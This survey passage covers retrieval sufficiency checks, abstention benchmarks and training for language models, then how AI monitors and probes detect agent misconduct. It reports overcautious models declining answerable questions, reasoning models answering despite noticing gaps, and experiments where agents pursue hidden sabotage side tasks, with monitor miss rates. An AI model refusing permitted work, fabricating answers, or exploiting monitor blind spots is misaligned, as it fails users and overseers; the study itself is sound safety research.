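- **Reading together** is meant for answers spread over several passages. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the five best passages. RINSE then measures how far the model's internal state lies in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient examples in training.

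Larger sets of passages tend to get higher raw scores, so RINSE corrects for size before adding the three together:

s = Σ [h − c(n) − μ] / σ

Here h is a reader's raw score and c(n) is the score expected for a set of n passages. The mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data are μ and σ. Suppose a reader gives a set of 20 passages a score of 4 when the expected score is 3. If μ is 0 and σ is 2, its score adds 0.5 to the total. All three readers have equal weight.

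The table gives pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. Self-RAG had the best average of the ten earlier methods in the comparison. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues fitted RINSE's coverage score, direction and corrections without using examples from that dataset.

| Dataset | Coverage alone | Answer span alone | Reading together alone | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
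| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.712 | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.827 | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| NeoQA | 0.799 | 0.508 | 0.583 | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | 0.861 | 0.644 | 0.714 | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | 0.762 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.941 | 0.855 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.695 | 0.744 | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

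No single reader worked on every dataset, because the datasets lack answers for different reasons. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote the unanswerable questions using words from the passage, so coverage is high even when the answer is missing. In NeoQA, the news articles that remain after a deletion still contain plausible names and dates, so the answer-span reader does no better than guessing. Coverage works well there because part of the question no longer has a match. Adding the readers together sometimes does worse than using the best one alone, but a live system can't choose the best one in advance because the kind of gap each query has is unknown. RINSE's lowest score on any dataset was 0.684, on SQuAD 2.0, while every single reader scored 0.583 or lower on at least one dataset.

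The clues described earlier, such as the number of passages in IIRC's evidence sets, raise some of these scores. When Chen and colleagues kept only IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score fell from 0.926 to 0.773, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774. Similar checks on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and NeoQA each removed one clue, and RINSE still scored seven to eleven points higher than GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna might have done better with a graded score, because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26% to 57% of pairs.

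RINSE also performed well on real search results. Chen and colleagues tested it on questions for which only one of two methods, keyword search or embedding search, had found all the needed passages. RINSE picked the complete set 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 80.0% for GPT-6 Luna and 67.4% for Self-RAG.

The median running time was 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, though the slowest 5% took about 600 milliseconds or more. Long passage lists reduce both speed and accuracy. Adding 20 passages from other questions to both sides of each pair lowered RINSE's average from 0.847 to 0.804.

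RINSE helped less as a gate in front of an answering model than its pairwise scores might suggest. Chen and colleagues placed it before 12 open models that already had instructions to decline when the evidence was missing. The gate reduced the share of cases answered from 64% to 51% when the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86% to 78% when it was sufficient. If both errors are equally bad, and the lost answers would have been right, the gate is worth using only when more than about 38% of queries lack sufficient evidence. RINSE may have helped less partly because a gate needs one cut-off for all queries, while pairwise accuracy is based only on comparisons between related examples.

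### When the passages contradict each other

None of RINSE's readers checks specifically for contradictions. If one help page gives a parking fee of $5 and another gives $8, both cover the question and offer an answer, so RINSE would probably accept them. Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient unless something else in the text resolves the contradiction.

A system should not abstain every time passages disagree, because the question may still have an answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) sorts the 458 questions in the CONFLICTS benchmark, each with up to ten documents, by whether an answer still exists.

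| Relation between the documents | Questions | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer |
| Some are outdated | 62 | Answer from the newest |
| Some contain obvious misinformation | 5 | Answer and ignore the misinformation |
| They give different, complementary answers | 115 | Abstain |
| They report conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Abstain |

A sufficiency check therefore needs the documents' dates and, ideally, some indication of which source is authoritative. "Abstain" is also a crude label for the complementary cases, since a system that can write a longer reply could report all the answers. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) sets a better standard for true contradictions. It counts "insufficient information" as a failure and requires the system to describe what the sources disagree about.

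Current systems often fail to recognise these cases. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on the categories for missing and conflicting evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a system that explicitly weighs conflicting sources. The system declined to answer in 68% of the cases where it should have declined, compared with 8% for basic RAG and 48% for a method that corrects poor retrieval. About 72% of its refusals were justified.

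### When the model already knows the answer

A model can answer correctly from insufficient passages if it learned the missing fact in training. Joren and colleagues found that, on standard test sets, leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came entirely from what the model had learned in training, while others needed it for only one missing step or were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. This learned knowledge helped much less on the smaller set labelled by people. With insufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10% of those questions correctly, abstained on 50% and answered 40% incorrectly.

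Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would therefore discard some correct answers. To avoid this, Joren and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. In most tests, the combination gave higher accuracy than the model's estimate alone when both answered the same share of questions. The gain exceeded 10 percentage points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the model answered only its most confident cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was over 5 points when the model answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue there was no gain, and the regression gave the sufficiency verdict a weight of zero.

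They also tried to train an answering model, Mistral 7B, to make this judgment itself by replacing a fifth of its training answers with "I don't know" on questions with insufficient passages. After training, the model abstained on only 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 12%.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define the sufficiency of evidence by how often a particular model answers correctly when given it, so the definition takes the model's memory into account. Their method, SuffiCE, shows the model a question with different subsets of the evidence, samples several answers for each subset and records the share that are right. It then trains the model to predict that share before it answers. On MuSiQue, this raised the AUROC of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence from 0.74 to 0.83.

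Varying the evidence for each question matters because calibration alone doesn't make confidence depend on the passages. A model that is right 90% of the time with the key passage and 10% of the time without it could report 50% confidence in both cases and still be calibrated on average.

The right definition of "enough" depends on what the system is meant to provide. A general assistant may only need to be correct, so it makes sense to count what the model learned in training. An employee who searches the firm's help pages expects an answer that those pages support, and a parking policy the model learned in training could be out of date. For that use, it is safer to judge only the question and the passages, as Chen and colleagues do. Their approach also lets the firm change its answering model without retraining the check, whereas SuffiCE's confidence applies only to the model that produced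 its training answers.

A check meant to judge only the passages can still draw on the model's memory. GPT-4o could answer more than half the questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA without passages, so Jain and Garimella removed those questions from their tests. A model that has memorized the missing fact may fail to detect that the passages lack it. Partial evidence may make this worse. In *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a set of Korean legal problems, models generally did worse with partial information than with clearly insufficient information, possibly because familiar keywords led them to fill in the rest from memory. Tests built on private or invented facts avoid this problem, as do the new Wikipedia articles described earlier. On NeoQA's invented news events, the four methods that judged a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, no better than guessing.

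## Getting the answering model to decline

Many systems don't check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question, and existing checks sometimes miss that the answer is absent. The answering model then has to detect this itself. When the passages lack the answer, the model should decline only if its instructions limit it to them or it can't answer from its training either.

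*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this using the history of the video game Minecraft. (This is a separate team from the Thakur and colleagues who made NoMIRACL.) The system searches the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages. A language model wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages that editors created later. In one of the 300, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. A search of the older pages finds leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own armor value.

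A model might have learned about the newer items in training, so the researchers also asked the 300 questions without any search. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed from older rules of the game. The other models scored no higher, which suggests that they hadn't learned the new pages either. After the researchers removed words that occur in page titles, a classifier could barely tell the two groups of questions apart by their wording (AUROC 0.57).

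The study tested 27 models. Thirteen of them have an optional thinking mode, in which the model reasons step by step before replying. Testing these thirteen with the mode on and off brought the total to 40 configurations. The prompt allowed models to use the passages or their own knowledge and told them to decline if neither contained the answer. Each configuration attempted every question without a search, with one search that returned five passages, and with iterative search, in which the model could request up to two more rounds.

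| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search improved the results in every row of the table, and correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations, even though the passages for these questions never contained the answer. Further searches significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and raised accuracy by less than one point.

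GPT-OSS 120B, for example, was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. Without searching, it invented three types. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After further rounds, it found the page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Extra text may cause part of the drop in correct abstention. For 11 models, returning ten passages in a single search instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and iterative search lowered it to 44.9%. Adding query rewriting and a reranker also lowered average correct abstention, from 54.7% to 49.8%, while raising accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models tested, though most of the individual drops were too small to be statistically significant. A likely reason is that a better search finds passages that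 come closer to answering the question but still don't answer it. A system that searches repeatedly should therefore recheck the evidence after the last round.

The models differed widely in how often they declined unanswerable questions. With one search and thinking off, Gemma 4 31B declined 83.3% of them and attempted 95.7% of answerable questions, while Qwen3-Next declined only 13.0% of the unanswerable ones. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The test did not include the strongest current models.

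### Premise denial

Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the value for golden horse armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the passages listed only the other four materials and that answering would require knowing whether a copper version existed.

Thakur and colleagues count premise denial as an error, even if the denial happens to be true, because the model has no grounds for it. What the user asks about may have come into existence after the date when the model's sources end. A player who has just picked up the armor can ignore the mistake, but an AI agent that requested the value might use 0 in its next steps.

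Counting denials as abstentions would hide large differences between models. With one search, Command A correctly declined 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models declined 35.1%, but with denials included, the rates would be 72.0% and 73.9%. One could argue that a denial at least warns the user that something is wrong, and some tests of false premises would give credit for it. One search raises the rate and iterative search lowers it whether or not denials are counted.

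The prompt may have encouraged some denials, because it didn't include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning helps. A developer can easily try it by putting today's date and the date of the collection in the prompt.

### Reasoning models often notice the gap and answer anyway

Without a search, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention significantly for 8 of the 13 models that allow the comparison and raised it for none. The average drop across the 13 was 14 points. Over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and counting premise denials as abstentions would eliminate the drop. With one search, thinking made no difference on average, because correct abstention rose 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell 11.6 points for the other seven.

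*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem on a broader set of questions. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated facts or missing details. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, and their abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. Giving them more time to reason generally made abstention worse.

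The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training rewards that favour definite, checkable answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and added few needless abstentions. These models date from early 2025 or before, and none were given search results.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how five open models reason about mathematics problems that lack necessary information. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reworking the problem until it ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted these stuck models and asked for an immediate answer, the model correctly declined at some point in more than half of the cases. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations,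 and by the end of the reasoning most of these distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. The models therefore had much of the information needed to abstain but did not use it.

### Why some models decline too much

Models in other experiments make the opposite error and decline questions they can answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested small open models on short factual questions in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (AAAI 2026). They first sampled 16 answers to each question without passages to determine which questions a model knew. Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it knew when it had no passages, 36% when it had ten irrelevant passages, and none when one of the ten contained the answer.

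Irrelevant passages made the model decline more often, but not more selectively. The published rates imply that it declined about 37% of the questions it didn't know, almost the same share as of the questions it did know.

These results fit with DeclineCraft's once the model's knowledge and the passages are considered separately.

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
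| Model knows the answer | It should answer | It should answer from memory, but may needlessly abstain |
| Model doesn't know the answer | It should answer from the passages | It should abstain, but may give a false answer or deny the premise |

Passages that contain nothing on the subject make a model more likely to decline. This helps on DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, since the model doesn't know the answers either, but it also makes models decline questions they could have answered, as happened with the questions Zhou and colleagues' models already knew. DeclineCraft could show little of this error because the search found the source passage for 91% of its answerable questions. Near misses can make a model less likely to decline, as the Magma Cube page did, by giving it something to answer with.

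The prompt also affects how often a model declines. Thakur and colleagues gave nine configurations a single passage per question and the RefusalBench prompt, which instructs the model to use only that passage. The configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction, because the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. A firm that wants answers only from its help pages can reduce these refusals by improving the search.

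### Training on "I don't know"

The simplest training method is refusal-aware fine-tuning, also called R-tuning. The developer asks the model a set of training questions, then fine-tunes it on the same questions. The target is the correct answer for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for those it got wrong.

This teaches the model about its own memory, with no passages present. Zhou and colleagues compared it with versions that include passages during training. In one version, every passage is irrelevant, and the model is trained to give the correct answer if it can answer from memory and to refuse if it can't. In another, every passage is useful, and the model is trained to always give the correct answer. The table gives rates calculated from their published figures for Qwen2.5-7B.

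| Training | Known questions declined, all ten passages irrelevant | Unknown questions declined, all ten passages irrelevant | Right answers when one of ten passages is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| With irrelevant passages | 27% | 58% | 64% |
| With useful passages | 0% | 0% | 83% |

R-tuning made the model decline far more questions of every kind. Training with irrelevant passages improved its decisions about whether to answer when the search failed, but it also made the model rely less on passages in general and decline questions that a passage answered. If the search usually succeeds, the trained model would give fewer right answers than the untrained one.

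### Training on pairs of replies

Preference training uses two replies to the same question, a preferred one and a rejected one. Trust-Align uses it to teach a model to answer only from the retrieved documents and to abstain when they don't state the answer.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, also take the model's memory into account. Their method, DTA, samples several answers without passages to determine whether the model knows the answer, and asks GPT-4o whether the passages contain it. This sorts the training questions into the four cells of the table above. Each cell gets its own pairs:

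- If both sources have the answer, the correct answer beats "I don't know".
- If only the model knows it, the correct answer beats "I don't know" and any wrong answer that the irrelevant passages led to.
- If only the passages have it, the correct answer beats "I don't know" and the wrong answers that the model gave with or without the passages.
- If neither has it, "I don't know" beats every wrong answer. It also beats the correct one, because without support that would be a lucky guess.

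The main loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(τ · (log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)))

where p is the probability the model gives to a reply and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, log-probabilities of −4 for the preferred reply and −2 for the rejected one give a loss of 1.31. Changing them to −2 and −4 lowers it to 0.31, but so does changing them to −6 and −8, which makes the preferred reply less likely than before. Only the difference counts, as in the softmax loss for rankers. Sun and colleagues therefore add an ordinary training loss on the preferred reply, and without it the model almost never declined. A third, less important loss trains the model to predict which cell a question belongs to.

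A version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages never declined to answer. After DTA was applied, it declined 65% of the questions that neither source could answer. It answered 64% of the other questions correctly, down from 70%, and the published figures imply that it declined about 21% of them. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a right answer, DTA raises the combined total when more than about 9% of questions lie outside both sources, and about a third did in the test.

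Overall accuracy, which counts right answers and correct abstentions, was highest when the researchers sorted by both sources. It was 64% with all four cells, 59% with only the passages, and 46% with only the model's memory.

### Rewarding abstention

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, including some that decline to answer and name the missing information. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a program scores them. The model wrote several replies to each mathematics problem and was trained to favour those that scored above the group's average. About 30% of the problems were unsolvable. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

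| Reply | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the correct missing information | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the correct missing information | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the model is certain to solve any solvable problem. With these numbers, declining earns more on average only if the chance that the problem is unsolvable is above 67%, or above 87% if the model can't name what is missing. The extra reward for naming it discourages vague refusals and should produce more useful ones.

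The rewards depend on whether the problem has a solution, not on whether the model can find it. A model that can't solve a solvable problem loses a point for saying so but nothing for a wrong answer. Training therefore teaches it to spot defective problems but doesn't reward it for saying that it doesn't know the answer. The training also included no search results.

### Do the trained models judge better?

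Thakur and colleagues tested both Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1 on DeclineCraft with one search. The first two figures marked "about" below follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Unanswerable: correct abstention | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
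| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |

Trust-Align raised the smaller model's rates of correct and needless abstention by 54 points each. The 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined were only slightly harder than average, judging by the untrained model's 43.2% score on them. Thakur and colleagues conclude that this kind of training moves models along the existing trade-off between needless abstention and failing to abstain when they should.

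They caution that Trust-Align's training allows answers only from documents, while their test also accepts answers from memory. This difference can explain only a small part of the result. The search found the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that relied entirely on the passages could still have attempted about twice as many questions as Trust-Align did.

Abstain-R1 did somewhat better than that conclusion suggests. With its prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B correctly declined 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts on answerable questions by about 3. The trained model still didn't surpass the best untrained models, and most of the rise in correct abstention from 35.7% came from the prompt. A developer should try a new prompt or a different model before paying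 for training.

### Methods that reduce both errors

Some recent methods improve the trade-off itself by using information that the model already has.

Zhou and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model is confident without them, the system lets it answer from memory. The change in uncertainty when the passages are added helps show whether they are useful. The system applies a cut-off for declining only if the model seems to lack the answer either way. With ten irrelevant passages, the overall accuracy of the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on irrelevant passages was 67% with a single cut-off and 73% with this method. The share of questions it declined despite knowing the answer fell from 46% to 18%. The method needs repeated sampling, and these figures come only from cases where the search had failed completely.

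Liu and colleagues monitor the model's internal activations while it reasons. When these indicate an unsolvable problem, the system intervenes to encourage an abstention.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before and after | Solvable problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

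These gains far outweigh the drawbacks, so the model's judgment can improve without retraining. But a defect in a mathematics problem is visible in the problem, whereas the query "Zanzibar parking" gives no sign of whether a relevant page exists, so no one can assume the same gains in search without testing the method there.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, study agents that search repeatedly before answering, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. They found that a fixed reward for declining is risky. When they trained an agent from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 made it decline 99.9% of questions, because declining is much easier than searching. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also uses a fixed reward, for models that can stop partway through their reasoning, and uses its size to control how often they abstain.

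Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 called courage. With γ = 0.2, the reward for declining is 0.45 on a question the agent almost never gets right and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. Answering has a higher expected reward once the agent's chance of success is above about 25%. A further correction lowers the reward if the agent declines more often than expected and raises it if the agent declines less often.

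The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model that had first trained on examples of searching.

| Reward for declining | Questions declined | Right answers, out of all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with no adjustment | 1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 24% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.25 | 23% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 19% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

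The per-question reward gave about two points more right answers and slightly higher accuracy on attempted questions, at nearly the same rate of declining. This small improvement shows that Zhang and colleagues' agent became somewhat better at predicting its own failures, but because the scoring treats every question as answerable, it doesn't show whether the agent can recognise that an answer is absent.

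### What the reply should contain

DTA trains its models to decline with one fixed sentence, which says that the question is beyond the model's knowledge and the references. A developer can detect such a sentence easily, but it gives the user nothing to act on. For the help-page search, a more useful reply would be:

"I searched the firm's 10,000 help pages, as of 1 December, and found nothing about parking at the Zanzibar office. The closest page covers parking in Lisbon. I can't tell from these pages whether Zanzibar has parking."

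The reply names what the system searched, so the employee knows that a facilities manager or another database might still have the answer. It also gives the date of the collection, so the employee can see why the search found nothing if the office opened its garage last week. The program should insert the date and the number of pages from its own records, because a language model may make them up.

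Naming the closest page lets the employee judge whether the system understood the question. The reply should not quote the page's details, because a Lisbon parking fee next to a question about Zanzibar could be mistaken for the answer, as with the golden horse armor.

The last sentence prevents a premise denial. Thakur and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends "we could not verify that..." for a claim the system can't check. Their own prompt supplied a sentence for declining, but some models added to it that the item doesn't exist. A test that checks only for the declining sentence would count those replies as correct, so the tester should label abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers separately.

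When another program will read the reply, the system should return a separate status such as "not found". An agent that receives only text might extract "Lisbon" or "0 points" from it and use that as the answer.

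## Applying these methods to AI monitors

An AI monitor checks an AI system's work for misconduct. Most monitors read transcripts, which record the system's messages, its use of tools and sometimes its written reasoning. Others read activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. Either way, the monitor is doing a kind of search. The query is a description of the conduct to look for, such as "the agent hides a failed test from the user", and the candidates are the steps of a transcript.

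AI monitoring differs from document search mainly in how often the correct result is nothing. An employee who searches the help pages usually wants something that exists, but most transcripts contain no misconduct, so a monitor that always returned its best match would wrongly flag most of them.

### Ranking cases or raising an alarm

Suppose the firm with the help pages also runs a coding agent that produces 10,000 transcripts a day, and its reviewers can read 50. A ranking monitor scores all 10,000 and sends the 50 highest-scoring ones to the reviewers. It doesn't need a cut-off or a null option, because it always returns 50 transcripts and the reviewers decide whether any are bad. The scores only have to rank bad transcripts above the rest, so the measure to report is the share of bad transcripts that reach the top 50. On a day with 200 bad transcripts, however, at least 150 go unread,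 and reviewers may take hours to reach the bad ones in the top 50.

An alarm monitor judges each transcript separately, often while the agent is still working, and its alarm can block a reply or stop the agent. No budget limits the number of alarms, so the monitor needs a cut-off or a null option that lets it return nothing.

OpenAI has used monitors during and after sessions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reads sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. That timing would suit a ranking monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an alarm monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

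### When one transcript in 10,000 is bad

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct and an alarm monitor detects 90% of these cases. In a million transcripts, 100 contain misconduct and the monitor catches 90 of them. The false-alarm rate determines how many transcripts without misconduct it also flags.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
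| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A 1% false-alarm rate would be excellent for the help-page search, but here it makes more than 99% of the alarms false.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. If each false alarm wastes two minutes of a user's time, and each real alarm prevents ten hours of repairs, the monitor in the top row wastes 333 hours and saves 900. But users who see 111 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

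Developers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because these safeguards can also hinder harmless users, OpenAI lets people easily retry a prompt on a less capable model.

At these rates, if the monitor doesn't flag a transcript, the chance that the transcript is bad falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000, so a negative result on a single transcript is reliable. A claim that a whole month's traffic contained no misconduct is harder to support, because the monitor's misses may be correlated. If the month had three bad transcripts and the monitor had an independent 10% chance of missing each, it would miss all three only 0.1% of the time. But if all three involved the same kind of misconduct, which the monitor either recognises or doesn't,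 the chance of missing them all could be as high as 10%.

### Cut-offs set on innocent traffic

A developer can set a monitor's cut-off much as they would for a search system. They score clean controls, which are transcripts known to contain nothing to report, and choose a cut-off that only the permitted share of the controls exceeds. By the conformal rule described earlier, a 0.01% limit on false alarms requires at least 9,999 clean controls, and estimating the false-alarm rate accurately requires many more. A monitor that raises no alarm on 10,000 controls could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

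Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of such transcripts, but at these rates even a few bad ones matter. Suppose a developer takes a million unlabelled transcripts and sets the cut-off just below the 100th highest score, to allow 0.01% false alarms. If the million include 100 bad transcripts, and most of those score near the top, they will make up most of the 100 that were meant to be false alarms. The cut-off will then be too high, and the monitor will miss less obvious cases. To prevent this, someone should read the few hundred highest-scoring transcripts and remove the bad ones before setting the cut-off. Nobody has to read the rest, because low-scoring transcripts don't affect the cut-off.

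Anthropic has published flag rates for classifiers that guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the cut-offs for several versions so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. These figures include correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false-alarm rates can't be higher. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and each classifier caught 90% of those, about 18% of the final version's flags would be correct, compared with 2.4% of the previous generation's.

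An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the previous generation, reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder science test. If questions like GPQA's made up 0.1% of traffic, they would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate, but a chemist who asked them would be blocked about a quarter of the time. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on these questions at the same level of protection. A developer should still measure the rate separately for each group whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden conduct.

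### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Reading every transcript with a large language model can cost as much as running the agent. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations the agent's model has already computed. Probes often serve as the first stage of a cascade, much as a retriever does in search.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such a cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to separate from legitimate requests because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The cascade passes prompts that score below a lower cut-off on the probe, treats those above an upper cut-off as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars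 were wide.

Kramár and colleagues chose their cut-offs by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This follows the reasoning of Chow's rule, with the weights representing how serious each kind of error is. They also tested on kinds of prompts they had not used to set the cut-offs, which gives a more realistic estimate of performance after deployment.

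In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. Because the first stage only escalates cases, it can tolerate many false alarms. But as in search, the second stage can't recover anything the first one drops.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a longer sequence: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a response by people. OpenAI tests the system on simulated attacks and on recorded incidents, which can reveal misses. It also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal false alarms and misconduct nobody had simulated.

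### Sabotage probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

The research group FAR.AI tested whether probes can detect sabotage by AI agents. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary computing tasks and, in some runs, also told them to complete a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. The probes were trained on a different set of about 163,000 transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false.

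After each of the agent's tool calls, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the model's activations with the answer "Yes" filled in, then with "No", and used the difference. This removes any shift common to both scores, as subtracting BERT's null score does, so this part of the null-option approach carries over to monitoring.

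The wording of the question affected the number of false alarms. In one of the two test environments, the general question produced too many false alarms in long sessions, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead. A developer who doesn't know what form misconduct will take may not be able to write such a specific question.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in the two environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was much larger at a cut-off that gave false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. With one agent, a probe flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points. AUROC can hide such a difference because it summarizes performance across all cut-offs.

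Even an AUROC of 0.987 may be too low for detecting rare events. The next table gives estimates of how much misconduct a monitor would detect at three false-alarm rates, assuming two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples.

| AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.987 | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
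| 0.9998 | over 99% | 97% | 90% |

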